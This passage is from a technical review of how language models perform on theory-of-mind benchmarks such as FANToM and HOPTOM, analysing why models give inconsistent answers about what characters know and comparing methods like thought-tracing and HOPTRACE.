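| Mistral 7B Instruct, version 0.3 | 0.86 | 0.33 | 0.30 |

Both families improved at reading but not at predicting behaviour. Aoshima and Akiyama conclude that theory of mind did not develop along with reading comprehension. They report that behaviour scores generally rose across the Mistral series, but versions 0.1 and 0.3 don't show this. The rise must come from the two other Mistral models they tested, one of which, Ministral 8B, is slightly larger.

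A falling score doesn't necessarily mean a model has lost an ability. Before instruction tuning, Llama 2 scored 0.46 on the "Sally-Anne" questions and 0.54 on the "deception" ones, which is close to no preference. Llama 3 scored 0.34 and 0.36. The wrong option in SimpleToM is what the person would do if they knew the hidden fact. A model that barely follows the story will score around 0.5, while one that understands the hidden fact but overlooks the person's ignorance of it will score lower. The newer Llama models could therefore be following the stories better but more reliably treating the person as if they knew the hidden fact.

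Instruction training had a similar effect. It improved reading and lowered the "deception" score in all five models that the researchers tested before and after training. However, they did not use the chat format that the trained versions had learned, which may have put those versions at a disadvantage.

### Reasoning training or a prompt to reason?

Most models from 2023 did worse than children aged seven to ten on a set of classic psychological tests. When De Haan and colleagues repeated the tests, GPT-5 made one partial mistake. Tests of this kind no longer distinguish between the strongest models, but FANToM's All score still did in 2025.

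Using the 2025 scores, de Haan and colleagues note that the advantage of reasoning models over most others is greatest on FANToM. They suggest that requiring every answer to be right exposes the inconsistency of models without reasoning training. They list o1-preview's 44.4% beside GPT-4o's 11.1%, but leave out that GPT-4o scored 40.7% with chain of thought. That one extra instruction in the prompt closed nearly all of the gap between the two models.

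Kim and colleagues conclude almost the opposite from the same data. They argue that training on mathematics and programming doesn't carry over to social reasoning, partly because o1 scored 37.9% on FANToM while GPT-4o with chain of thought scored 40.7%. That difference is much too small to support their argument, and o1-preview scored higher than both.

Prompting helped some families much more than others. The table shows the share of sets in which a model answered every question in one group correctly, including the list and yes/no questions.

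| | All "who can answer?" | With chain of thought | All "who knows?" | With chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 33.3 | 53.7 | 32.7 | 71.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.4 | 41.5 | 0.0 | 23.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 7.5 | 24.5 | 2.0 | 27.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 5.7 | 3.8 | 2.0 | 27.5 |

Llama and Qwen are about the same size, and chain of thought raised both models' "who knows?" scores by more than 20 points. It also greatly improved Llama's score on "who can answer?", but not Qwen's, so Qwen's All score could not have exceeded 3.8%. That low score reflects trouble with the "who can answer?" questions more than a general inability to keep track of the conversation.

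DeepSeek R1 scored well above the prompted Llama, Gemini and Qwen models, so reasoning training may have helped it. De Haan and colleagues suggest comparing R1 with DeepSeek V3, the model DeepSeek trained it from. Researchers could test the effect of reasoning training this way, letting V3 use chain of thought.

### Why do small reasoning models fail whole sets?

At high effort, o3-mini got one of about 53 FANToM sets right. The same model did better than DeepSeek R1 on MMToM-QA, a test about what a person searching a house believes and wants.

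| | All "who can answer?" | All "who knows?" | Product of the two | FANToM All | BigToM | MMToM-QA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1, high effort | 44.8 | 63.0 | 28.2 | 37.9 | 98.8 | 76.5 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 62.1 | 48.1 | 29.9 | 37.9 | 96.8 | 49.0 |
| o1-mini | 41.5 | 23.5 | 9.8 | 9.4 | 97.6 | 60.0 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 17.0 | 11.8 | 2.0 | 0.0 | 95.2 | 55.0 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 35.8 | 33.3 | 11.9 | 1.9 | 97.2 | 71.5 |
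| QwQ 32B preview | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 93.6 | 51.5 |

De Haan and colleagues classify the weak performers as distilled models, which learn from the outputs of a larger model, and say they have no satisfactory explanation for the low scores. Some of OpenAI's "mini" models may not be distilled.

A high BigToM score alongside a low All score is common among models of that period, so it needs no explanation specific to reasoning models. Nearly every model did well on the corrected version of BigToM, including Llama 3.3 70B, which scored 96.4% there and zero on FANToM when asked directly. QwQ's results resemble those of Qwen 2.5 72B, from the same developer.

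High-effort o3-mini's result is harder to explain. It got both groups right in only one set, but would have done so in about six (12%) if its errors on the two groups had been independent. For o1 and R1, the All score is well above what independent errors would give, because their errors on the two groups tended to fall in the same sets.

The remaining part of the All score is the two-choice belief question. A set contains about two of these on average, so o3-mini would have to answer only about 40% of them correctly to bring six sets down to one. That is worse than guessing, yet the model answered 99.5% of the false-belief questions in the reworded ToMi stories correctly. The estimate is very rough because only one set passed, but it suggests that something went wrong with the belief questions in particular.

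Answer format is a plausible cause. Kim and colleagues gave the reasoning models extra formatting instructions and report much lower scores without them. If o3-mini sometimes explained a belief in its own words instead of naming an option, the software could have marked a sensible answer wrong. But o3-mini may also have chosen the wrong option, as InstructGPT usually did in 2023.

Format explains the other low scores less convincingly. More reasoning effort raised o3-mini's score on "who can answer?" from 17.0% to 35.8% and on "who knows?" from 11.8% to 33.3%. Extra reasoning would not obviously help so much if unreadable answers were the main problem. It seems more likely that o3-mini made real mistakes about who had heard what, and that a separate problem with the belief questions made it fail most of the sets it would otherwise have passed.

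### Models released since the rerun

No preprint found so far reports an All score for a model newer than those in the rerun. In September 2026, You and colleagues tested GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 on a different benchmark, HOPTOM, and both models still missed many nested beliefs. Chung and colleagues used FANToM in October 2026 but scored each question separately.

Their version has 1,805 two-option questions, and the models had to reply with an option's label. The OpenAI models appear here in order of release.

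| Model | Year of release | Single-question accuracy on FANToM |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 (November version) | 2023 | 77.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2024 | 75.3 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 2025 | 67.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 2026 | 72.2 |

The oldest OpenAI model did best, but two of the later ones are small, inexpensive versions, so this doesn't show that OpenAI's models got worse overall. Among the other models, DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 61.8% and Llama 3.1 8B scored 58.8%. Open-Jev-2B, a two-billion-parameter model built to choose among listed options, beat both with 71.5%.

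These figures are hard to reconcile with the rerun unless the set-up strongly affects the results. A model that answers 72.2% of questions correctly would pass about 2% of twelve-answer sets if its errors were independent. GPT-5.5, which was released before GPT-5.6 Luna, passed 67.4% of sets. DeepSeek V4 Pro passed more than 60% of sets, while V4 Flash answered barely 60% of single questions correctly.

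Flash and Luna may be weaker than the models in the rerun. But label-only replies also leave little room for written reasoning, and Chung and colleagues counted failed or unreadable replies as errors. On HOPTOM, extended thinking roughly tripled the average score on the deepest questions. Testing GPT-5.6 Luna on whole FANToM sets, once with label-only replies and once with time to reason, would show how much of the difference comes from the model.

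## What makes a model give incompatible answers about one scene?

Researchers normally give a model each question in a separate run, together with the whole scene, and the model keeps nothing from one run to the next. If it infers in the first run that Kailey was away when the others discussed the breed, it has to infer this again in the second, so the two answers can conflict.

Language models of this kind process text from left to right, so if the question comes after the conversation, the model processes the conversation the same way in every run. Whatever it has encoded about Kailey by the end of it is the same for all twelve questions, and its answers can diverge only once it reaches the question.

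Written reasoning can also make a model's answers about one scene diverge. *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling in a Behavior-Based Test* (2026) tested models in a game where a player must keep track of what a teammate knows. Reasoning models often copied parts of the set-up into their reasoning before choosing a move, while other models had to do the whole computation internally. The best models were nearly perfect when they could reason first. But a model that copies out the scene does so again for each question, and may copy it differently.

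Separate runs allow contradictions, but they don't explain why a model gets some answers wrong. Several causes are possible, and more than one may contribute.

| Possible cause | Where errors should appear |
|---|---|
| The model copies prominent words from the text | Where the wrong answer repeats the text |
| What the model has read leaks into what it attributes to a character | Where a character missed something, and always by crediting the character with too much |
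| The model works out who heard what, but not what they therefore believe | In belief questions, even if the prompt states who heard each line |
| The answer format causes trouble | In some formats more than others, even when everyone knows everything |
| The model has a different but defensible view of who knows what | Where people also disagree with the answer key |

### Copied words or leaked knowledge?

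On FANToM, copying and leakage often lead to the same wrong answer, and neither explains the wrong "no" answers about people who were present.

In *Perceptions to Beliefs*, Jung and colleagues tested what happens when the information a character missed is removed from the text, so that a model can't copy or leak it. Using FANToM's short conversations, they first asked models from 2023 and 2024 to name everyone who heard each line. Then they asked FANToM's usual questions in three ways: with the plain conversation, with the correct audience listed beside every line, and with only the lines that the character being asked about had heard. The table gives percentages for conversations in which somebody missed something.

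| | Lines with the audience named correctly | All: plain conversation | All: audience listed | All: only the lines heard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 97.0 | 1.7 | 2.8 | 33.6 |
| GPT-4o | 97.7 | 1.7 | 0.6 | 57.1 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 97.7 | 0.0 | 0.9 | 5.8 |
| Llama 3 70B | 98.0 | 0.6 | 2.0 | 16.1 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 89.2 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 3.9 |

Removing the lines a character missed raised GPT-4o's All score from near zero to 57.1%. Jung and colleagues conclude that the models have weak inhibitory control, the psychologists' term for the ability to suppress irrelevant information. The result is good evidence that the missed lines lowered the score, but it doesn't show how, because deleting them removes both the words a model might copy and the knowledge it might wrongly attribute to the character.

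Some other problem must also have caused failures. In conversations where everyone heard the information, GPT-4o passed only 10.2% of sets when it saw the lines the character had heard, even though there was no gap in anyone's knowledge for it to overlook. Claude 3 Sonnet passed fewer than 6% of sets even with the lines the character had missed removed, so those lines can't have been its main difficulty.

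A study in *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) looked for this kind of leakage, which psychologists call the curse of knowledge, more directly by varying what the model itself knew. Like the omniscient observer, GPT-4o-mini answered from reality and ignored what the characters believed. But GPT-4o did better when the text explicitly stated an object's location than when the model didn't know it, which is the opposite of what leakage predicts. Some of its errors came from confusing an object's identity with its position. GPT-5 was nearly perfect and showed no such bias.

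*Mechanist* (2026) examines a related failure, in which models confuse facts about the world with beliefs that a text attributes to somebody. It proposes that competing computations inside the model interfere with each other. In small open models from the Pythia and OLMo families, it identifies "belief heads", components whose removal makes the models worse at handling beliefs. However, the interfering knowledge in this failure comes from training, whereas Linda's dog appears only in the conversation.

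Rewording the conversation would distinguish copying from leakage. In one version, the others could describe the dog without using the words in the wrong option, while Kailey's later remarks share many words with that option. A model that copies should then change its answers, while one that overlooks her absence should keep them. Another version could report that Linda named the breed while Kailey was out, without saying which breed. The model would then have no breed to copy or leak, so any remaining errors about Kailey must have another cause.

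### From hearing to believing

The same experiment gives some support to the idea that models can identify who heard what but can't work out what those people believe. GPT-4o identified the right audience for 97.7% of lines. When Jung and colleagues gave it the right audience for every line, its All score did not improve. If missing this information were the only problem, the score should have risen.

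A model can do well at naming the audience for each line by repeating the same list of names until someone says goodbye, because most lines have the same audience as the line before. It doesn't have to connect a fact with the people who were there when it was mentioned.

The way the researchers presented the audience may also have caused trouble. They turned the conversation into structured data, with a list of names attached to each line, and on ToMi's short stories this change had large and opposite effects on two models:

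| ToMi questions answered correctly (%) | True belief: plain story | True belief: audience listed | False belief: plain story | False belief: audience listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 73.0 | 48.0 | 29.0 | 72.4 |
| Llama 3 70B | 45.4 | 81.0 | 80.3 | 32.0 |

Haiku got much better at false beliefs and worse at true ones, while Llama did the reverse. The lists seem to have changed which answer each model tended to give. They should have made little difference if the models couldn't infer beliefs from perceptions. The false-belief scores of all five models in the FANToM table rose to at least 97% when the researchers removed the scenes that the character had missed.

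Misreading the questions is as unlikely an explanation on FANToM as on Hi-ToM. *Mind Your Theory* reports that GPT-4o was nearly perfect at stating which order of belief the questions required, but also points out that such questions make the order obvious. A question about what Mary will do does not indicate the order.

Models made some of their errors on Ullman's altered stories because they lacked knowledge about transparent containers. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, report that many of these errors disappeared once the story stated the missing information. Such gaps are less likely to matter on FANToM, where any character who hears the breed mentioned knows it.

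Researchers could test whether the model infers what a character believes from what she heard by adding one sentence to the prompt. One version would say that Kailey did not hear the lines about the dog, and another would say that she does not know the breed. If only the second version fixed the remaining answers, the model would be failing to infer that Kailey does not know the breed because she missed those lines. If neither version fixed them, the problem would be in producing the answer.

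### Lists, labels and different readings

The best evidence for problems with format comes from FANToM's control conversations, in which nobody misses anything. Claude 3 Opus's lists and yes/no answers disagreed even there, and leakage can't explain that. But format can't be the whole explanation, since Llama 3 and GPT-4 Turbo did far worse when a character had missed part of the conversation.

Models also contradict themselves in this way on questions that don't involve theory of mind. Ohmer, Bruni and Hupkes (2024), in *From Form(s) to Meaning*, asked GPT-3.5 to paraphrase or translate a question, then compared its answers to the two versions. Because the model had produced the second version itself, it should have treated the two as equivalent. It often gave different answers, even about simple facts. In follow-up tests, the researchers traced this to the model understanding the task differently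 depending on the wording. GPT-3.5 would therefore presumably have contradicted itself sometimes on FANToM even if it had reasoned about the characters perfectly.

Researchers could test whether these contradictions are specific to theory of mind by adding control questions that don't involve mental states. They could keep the conversation and replace "Who knows the breed?" with "Who spoke after Kailey left?", then ask the yes/no version for each person. A model that contradicts itself equally often on both sets has a general problem with lists and yes/no questions. Any extra contradictions on the knowledge questions would need an explanation involving knowledge or belief.

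Some apparent contradictions may instead come from defensible readings, as with Nina and Elena. A cautious reader might also say that David knows the breed because he was there, but not that he could name it, since he never names it in the conversation.

If a model consistently applied a different rule from the answer key's about who knows what, its answers would disagree with the key but agree with each other. Such a rule seems unlikely to explain GPT-4's results in 2023, when most of its failures on individual characters involved a contradiction. It better explains GPT-5.5's excessive caution, though the published examples don't show whether that caution was consistent.

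A model's answers may be marked wrong because it takes a different view from the answer key of who knows what. Stating the key's rules in the prompt would test this. The FANToM prompts in *PICTURE* (2026) do so by telling the model that what a character knows depends on whether they were present. If failures persisted with that rule in the prompt, a different view could no longer excuse them. Having several people answer the disputed questions without seeing the key would show which readings are reasonable.

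### Do written-out beliefs match the answers?

If a model has one account of a scene, it should be able to give that account when asked. In *OmniToM*, Bawatneh, Sapkota and colleagues (2026) had models read 895 stories from ToMBench and write out the facts and every character's relevant beliefs, including beliefs about other people's beliefs. They compared the results with reference lists containing 22,343 statements in all. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the reference lists, after doing best among the candidate models on 21 other stories that people had annotated.

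GPT-5 judged which of a model's statements matched the reference. The extraction score, F1, combines the share of the model's statements that matched with the share of reference statements the model recovered. The researchers also gave the models ToMBench's ordinary multiple-choice questions about the same stories. The last two columns cover only the false-belief stories.

| | Extraction, all stories | Answers, all stories | Extraction, false belief | Answers, false belief |
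|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 61.6 | 80.7 | 71.6 | 91.4 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 58.0 | 54.0 | 72.4 | 59.8 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 56.5 | 71.1 | 54.6 | 89.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 55.8 | 77.3 | 56.5 | 91.8 |
| Mistral Large 123B | 53.5 | 73.5 | 71.3 | 85.2 |
| Qwen3 32B | 51.6 | 70.0 | 57.3 | 83.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 47.1 | 71.3 | 64.1 | 88.7 |
| Qwen3 8B | 42.7 | 63.3 | 49.7 | 63.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37.2 | 60.8 | 48.3 | 65.1 |

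Across all stories, the correlation between the models' rankings for writing out beliefs and for answering questions is only 0.40. Without Gemma, it rises to 0.81. On the false-belief stories, Gemma was the best of the nine models at writing out beliefs and the worst at answering questions about them. Mistral Small wrote much poorer lists of beliefs but answered nearly 90% of the questions correctly.

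A model's answers about a story can contradict the beliefs it writes out for the characters. In one story, Zhang Wei leaves a terrace and Xiao Gang then moves a shirt from a box to a drawer. Llama 3.3 answered all six questions correctly, including that Xiao Gang expects Zhang Wei to look in the box. But when it wrote out the beliefs, it said Xiao Gang believes that Zhang Wei knows about the move. In another story, Bohan sees Xiuya's enormous dog and jokes that she has an elephant. Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised the joke in its answer, then listed "Xiuya has an elephant" among Bohan's beliefs. It appears to have copied again, this time from what Bohan said.

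Most models were much better at recovering facts than at assigning beliefs to people. Mistral Small scored 86.1 on facts and 42.3 on first-order beliefs. Bawatneh and colleagues conclude that models have trouble tracking which information each person has. This fits the idea that models fail somewhere between the events and the beliefs that follow from them, but the results don't show at which step. The extra layer in a second-order belief did not consistently lower scores. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 52.9 on first-order beliefs and 54.9 on higher-order ones.

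In a separate task, models received the reference beliefs and labelled each one in seven ways. One label, access, recorded whether a belief was private, shared by some of the characters or public. The best model got this label right 74.6% of the time. Mistral Small labelled only 9.9% of the shared beliefs as shared. The benchmark's definitions may account for some of these errors, because an unshared belief counts as private even if it is about a public event.

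Extraction scores also depend heavily on the judge and the prompt. When the researchers replaced GPT-5 with Llama 3.3 as the judge, the scores of the five models they rechecked rose by 14 to 19 points. On the 21 annotated stories, Llama 3.3's own score rose from 36.2 with the simplest prompt to 67.5 with detailed instructions and examples. A low score may therefore mean that the prompt didn't make clear which beliefs the researchers wanted.

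The lists and the answers came from separate runs, so a mistake in a list can't have caused a mistake in an answer. A stricter test would be to put a list in the prompt, change one belief in it and ask all the linked questions. If only the answers that depend on that belief changed, the model would be using the list as its account of the scene.

### What researchers find inside the models

Researchers can also look for characters' beliefs in a model's internal activity. In *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) used stories from BigToM. In one story, Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk and a coworker swaps it for almond milk, but Noor sees the swap in only one of the story's two versions. The researchers followed each story with a statement such as "The milk pitcher contains almond milk", then recorded the activity of the model's attention heads,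 the components that carry information from earlier words to later ones.

For each head, the researchers trained two probes, which are simple formulas for predicting from the head's activity whether the statement is true. One probe was trained on what was really true and the other on what Noor would think. In Mistral 7B, the probes could predict what was really true from many heads. Most heads did no better than chance on Noor's view, but a small group in the middle layers predicted it with over 80% accuracy. *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (2025) found heads that separate the two views in models that also process video.

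A probe can pick up information that the model never uses, so Zhu and colleagues tested whether this information affects the model's answers. They shifted the activity of the best heads in the direction that stood for "true for Noor, false in reality" while the model answered BigToM's belief questions, and counted how often it answered correctly for both versions of a story. The last column, calculated from their percentages, shows how often it answered correctly for only one.

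| | True belief | False belief | Both right | Only one right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 95% | 33% | 31% | 66% |
| Mistral 7B, steered | 85% | 66% | 58% | 35% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 73% | 47% | 37% | 46% |
| DeepSeek 7B, steered | 63% | 74% | 38% | 61% |

Steering nearly doubled the share of pairs that Mistral got entirely right. Steering in random directions had almost no effect, so the activity the probes found does influence the answers. Steering also raised DeepSeek's false-belief score by 27 points, but DeepSeek got hardly any more pairs right. When it gets just one version right, it has usually named the same milk in both, which means it has ignored what Noor saw. Steering made these identical answers more common and mostly changed which milk DeepSeek named.

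Directions found with belief questions partly carried over to other kinds of question, which is the best evidence here that several kinds share a representation. These directions raised Mistral's share of complete pairs from 26% to 33% on questions about what a character will do, and from 16% to 22% on questions that require inferring a belief from an action. DeepSeek's share rose from 31% to 37% on the first kind but fell from 29% to 28% on the second.

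Such representations may depend on the wording of the prompt. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes work by Bortoletto and colleagues in which the omniscient view stayed fairly stable when the prompt changed, but the representations of other people's beliefs shifted, even when the change should not have mattered. These belief representations were more reliable in larger models and in models trained to follow instructions. If the wording of a question has the same effect, a model could give incompatible answers to two questions about Kailey after reading the same conversation.

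Probes show that information is present, but not how a model arrives at an answer. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, traced the steps in Llama 3 70B. In a story of the kind they used, Bob fills a bottle with beer, Carla fills a cup with coffee, and the question is what Bob believes the bottle contains. The model's layers process the text one after another, and the answer takes shape in stages:

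1. The model marks each character, container and drink by its order of appearance, so that Bob is the first character and beer the first drink.
2. It stores the markers for Bob and the bottle together with the word "beer".
3. When the question mentions Bob and the bottle, the model uses their markers to find the matching entry, which gives it the marker for "first drink".
4. It uses that marker to fetch the word "beer".

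Prakash and colleagues call each retrieval a lookback. They tested the account by copying internal states from one story to another. In one test, the original story mentioned beer and then coffee, and the right answer was coffee. The other story mentioned different drinks, and its answer was tea, the first one mentioned. When they copied the state at the end of the prompt from a late layer of the other story's run into the original's, the model's answer changed from coffee to tea. When they copied it from a middle layer, the answer changed to beer, because at that stage the model held only a reference to the first drink.

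If the story adds that Bob can see what Carla does, the model performs another lookback. It creates a marker for that sentence and later uses it to retrieve information about Carla, apparently her place in the order of characters. The researchers found that this information affects how the model represents Bob's awareness when it processes the words of the question and answer. So in these stories, the model seems to store the pieces of information as it reads and combine them into Bob's belief only when asked about it.

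This would explain how the same reading of a conversation can lead to incompatible answers, because each question triggers its own retrieval, and one may succeed where another fails. The experiments on nested beliefs by You and colleagues fit this picture, since the wrong answers depended on the wrong paragraph. But Prakash and colleagues studied only 80 stories at a time, all of which the model had answered correctly, and they chose models that were good at the task. The stories have two characters and state outright who can see whom. The study therefore shows that a model can answer such questions by a systematic method, but not what goes wrong when it fails.

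It also leaves open whether the model uses the same stored information to answer list, yes/no and belief questions. The copying method could test this on FANToM. Researchers would run the model on one conversation in which Kailey leaves and another in which she stays, then copy only the internal state that records her absence from the first run into the second. If the model uses that record for every question, all its answers about Kailey should change together. If only some change, the model is answering linked questions from different information.

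## Which methods narrow the gap?

Thought-tracing, which gives a model a running account of what a character perceives and thinks, has produced some of the clearest gains on whole question sets. Combined with chain of thought, it raised GPT-4o's All score on FANToM from 40.7% to 54.7%. Other methods make a model much better at belief questions without helping it pass more sets, and some make it pass fewer. Several promising methods have only single-question scores, so their effect on the gap is unknown.

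### Hiding what a character missed

Early methods were meant to stop models from assuming that characters know things they missed. SymbolicToM (2023) has a language model build a graph of each character's beliefs before it answers questions. SimToM (2024) is simpler and uses two prompts. In the first, the model picks out the events the character knows about, and in the second, it answers from those alone. For a question about Kailey, this should leave out the remarks about the golden retriever. Jung and colleagues' PercepToM works similarly, but the model first identifies who heard each line.

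Zheng, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *CogRSI*, tested several methods on the same model, Qwen3.5-35B, with extended thinking turned off. On FANToM's short conversations, chain of thought got 68.2% of belief questions right and passed 14.4% of sets on All*. PercepToM got 81.0% of belief questions right but passed only 5.0% of sets. (FANToM's official scorer gave PercepToM a higher total, which the researchers could not reproduce from the individual answers.)

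The next table gives results for a smaller sample of 187 sets. "Vote" means the model answered each question several times and the most common response was used as its answer.

| Method | All* |
|---|---|
| Direct question | 8.0 |
| Chain of thought | 13.2 |
| Chain of thought, vote of six | 17.6 |
| Chain of thought, vote of nine | 18.0 |
| SimToM | 1.1 |
| PercepToM | 2.0 |
| PercepToM's filter on every question, vote of six | 3.7 |
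| PercepToM's filter on belief questions only, vote of six | 23.7 |
| CogRSI | 28.0 |

Filtering only the belief questions produced a far better score than filtering all the questions, so the filter must have lowered scores mainly on the list and yes/no questions. A list question is about everyone in the conversation, so one character's view of the conversation may not be enough to answer it.

The effect also depends on the model. On the larger Qwen3.5-122B, PercepToM scored 6.2%, compared with 3.0% for direct questions and 11.6% for chain of thought. In Jung and colleagues' own tests, showing GPT-4o only the lines a character had heard worked far better.

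Voting helped, but voting over nine answers was hardly better than voting over six. If the model's mistakes were mostly random, voting should have removed nearly all of them. For example, if a model gets a yes/no question right in 80% of independent attempts, a vote of nine would be right about 98% of the time. Most of the failed sets therefore probably contain at least one question that the model usually gets wrong.

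CogRSI, Zheng and colleagues' own method, keeps the whole conversation and marks who heard each line. It collects four answers from the marked version and two from the plain one. For belief questions, the four come from only the lines the character heard. If the two versions lead to different answers, the model chooses between them using a written rule that a character knows only what they witnessed, were told or could work out from their own actions.

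On All*, CogRSI scored 10 points higher (95% confidence interval 4.0 to 15.7) than a vote of nine, which uses about as much text. But on single questions from seven benchmarks that the researchers had not used to develop CogRSI, it averaged 65.2% and the vote of nine averaged 66.2%.

### Thought-tracing

In 2025, Kim and colleagues proposed a method that follows one character through a scene and keeps several guesses about what that character is thinking. It borrows from sequential Monte Carlo, a statistical technique for tracking something hidden by maintaining a set of weighted guesses and revising them as evidence arrives. A language model does each step. Applied to Kailey, it would work like this:

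1. **Parse the scene.** The model separates what Kailey does and says from everything else, and notes what she perceives at each point. It should record that she didn't hear the remark about the golden retriever.
2. **Propose hypotheses.** It writes four descriptions of what she may be thinking and gives them equal weight.
3. **Update them.** As the conversation continues, it revises each hypothesis in light of what she has perceived and done so far.
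4. **Weight them.** When Kailey speaks or acts, the model judges how likely that would be under each hypothesis, choosing from six options that run from "very likely (around 90%)" to "very unlikely (below 10%)". The method turns these into weights that add up to 1. Likelihoods of 90%, 50%, 50% and 10%, for example, would become weights of 0.45, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.05.
5. **Resample.** If a few hypotheses hold most of the weight, the method draws four new ones from the old set in proportion to their weights. Likely hypotheses may appear more than once and unlikely ones tend to drop out. If the hypotheses become too similar, the model rephrases them.
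6. **Summarise.** For each point in the scene, the model combines the hypotheses into one description, giving more space to those with more weight.

The model then answers questions with this account of Kailey's thoughts in its context. The method produces the account without using the questions, so the same account could be used for every question about her.

The table shows All scores on FANToM.

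| | Direct | Chain of thought | Thought-tracing | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 11.1 | 40.7 | 41.5 | 54.7 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1.9 | 17.0 | 30.2 | 45.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.0 | 1.9 | 1.9 | 32.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0 | 11.3 | 9.4 | 17.0 |

Gemini was the only model for which thought-tracing alone was clearly better than chain of thought. The combination did best for every model, but the test had only about 53 question sets. Compared with chain of thought, it raised the number of correct sets from one to 17 for Qwen and from nine to 24 for Gemini, which are convincing gains. The smaller gains, from 22 to 29 for GPT-4o and from six to nine for Llama, could be chance.

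Adding chain of thought to thought-tracing slightly lowered GPT-4o's scores on the two groups of questions about who can answer and who knows, but raised its All score by 13 points. Either its answers to the belief questions improved, or more of its errors occurred in the same sets. Kim and colleagues don't report a separate belief score that would show which happened.

Some of the scores below, which are all for single questions, fell with thought-tracing, although the paper on the method says it improves every model on every benchmark. On MMToM-QA, which asks about a person searching a house, thought-tracing lowered Llama's accuracy from 47.0% to 44.0%. On BigToM, Llama scored 96.4% when asked directly and 77.0% with thought-tracing and chain of thought together. On the reworded ToMi stories, thought-tracing made GPT-4o much better at false-belief questions but lowered its true-belief score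 from 80.5% to 67.5%.

Kim and colleagues also removed parts of the method to see which mattered. Without the notes on what the character perceives, GPT-4o's All score with thought-tracing fell by 17.0 points and Gemini's by 20.8, while Llama's fell to zero. Giving every hypothesis the same weight made no difference to GPT-4o's score and lowered the other two models' scores by only 5.7 and 2.5 points. The weights may have had little effect because FANToM's conversations give little evidence for favouring one hypothesis over another. For example, Kailey's remarks after she returns would sound much the same whether or not she knew the breed.

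The weights can also favour a bad guess. In MMToM-QA, when a person kept passing an object without touching it, models often guessed that the person was looking for that object, even though someone who sees an object repeatedly and keeps searching probably wants something else.

### HOPTRACE: one record for every question

With thought-tracing, the model still answers every question separately. In HOPTRACE, which You and colleagues introduced with their HOPTOM benchmark, a language model reads the story once and turns it into a list of records, and a fixed program looks up every answer in that list.

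Consider this invented story. Rosa and Tom put a key in a drawer together, and Tom leaves. Rosa moves the key to a jar. Tom watches through the window, but Rosa doesn't notice him. The model should produce two records:

| Record | Where the key is | Who sees it, and who knows that they see it | Whose own belief changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Drawer | Rosa and Tom, together | Rosa and Tom |
| 2 | Jar | Tom sees Rosa see it, but she doesn't know that he does | Rosa and Tom |

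HOPTRACE represents the first case as a group, {Rosa, Tom}, and the second as an arrow, Tom → Rosa. To answer a question, the program takes the names in order and searches from the latest record backwards until it finds one that supports them:

- For a single name, the record must have changed that person's own belief.
- For a longer chain, the first person must be in the outermost group of people who saw the event. Each later name must be in the same group as the name before it or one arrow further along.

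| Question | Record used | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Where does Tom think the key is? | 2 | Jar |
| Where does Tom think Rosa thinks it is? | 2 | Jar |
| Where does Rosa think Tom thinks it is? | 1 | Drawer |
| Where does Tom think Rosa thinks Tom thinks it is? | 1 | Drawer |

The arrow in record 2 leads from Tom to Rosa but not back, so the program can't use that record to answer the last two questions. It goes back to the last event that Rosa and Tom knew they shared. The program also finds the record behind each shorter chain, which lets a reader check how the beliefs differ, but it takes the answer only from the record that supports the full chain.

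You et al. compared HOPTRACE with chain of thought and two methods that use many prompts per story. TimeToM arranges each character's beliefs along a timeline, and RecToM, from *Mind the Perspective* (2026), works through nested views recursively. The table gives average single-question accuracy for GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Pro on HOPTOM's certified questions, in which a different event determines each layer of belief.

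| | First order | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 90.3 | 62.0 | 49.8 | 39.3 | 34.8 |
| TimeToM | 72.5 | 67.5 | 45.8 | 48.3 | 42.5 |
| RecToM | 74.5 | 64.8 | 49.0 | 45.0 | 41.3 |
| HOPTRACE | 91.8 | 67.0 | 72.8 | 70.3 | 81.0 |

HOPTRACE made little difference at the first two orders but a large difference from the third order on. It also improved on extended thinking, raising average accuracy from 60.5% to 83.2% at the fourth order and from 57.9% to 85.8% at the fifth.

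HOPTRACE also used far fewer tokens (word pieces) than the other two methods. It answered nine questions about a story in one call to the model, using about 4,200 tokens. For five questions, TimeToM used about 86,000 tokens and RecToM about 165,000.

You et al. don't report how often any method answered every question about a story correctly, but the single-question scores put an upper limit on it. With HOPTRACE, GPT-6 Sol could have answered all five certified questions correctly for at most 67% of the stories. If its errors were independent, the figure would be about 29%. With chain of thought, the two figures are 42% and 5%. HOPTRACE's actual figure may be well above 29%, because one bad record can cause several errors in the same story, but it could also be lower.

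*Mind the Perspective* doesn't show whether RecToM narrows the gap on FANToM. RecToM answered up to 97.5% of 324 belief questions correctly, but these didn't include the list or yes/no questions that cause many sets to fail.

### When the shared record is wrong

A shared record makes answers agree with each other, whether or not they are right. Suppose the model mistakenly records that Rosa and Tom watched the key go into the jar together. The program will then give two consistent but wrong answers: that Rosa thinks Tom thinks the key is in the jar, and that Tom thinks Rosa thinks Tom thinks so.

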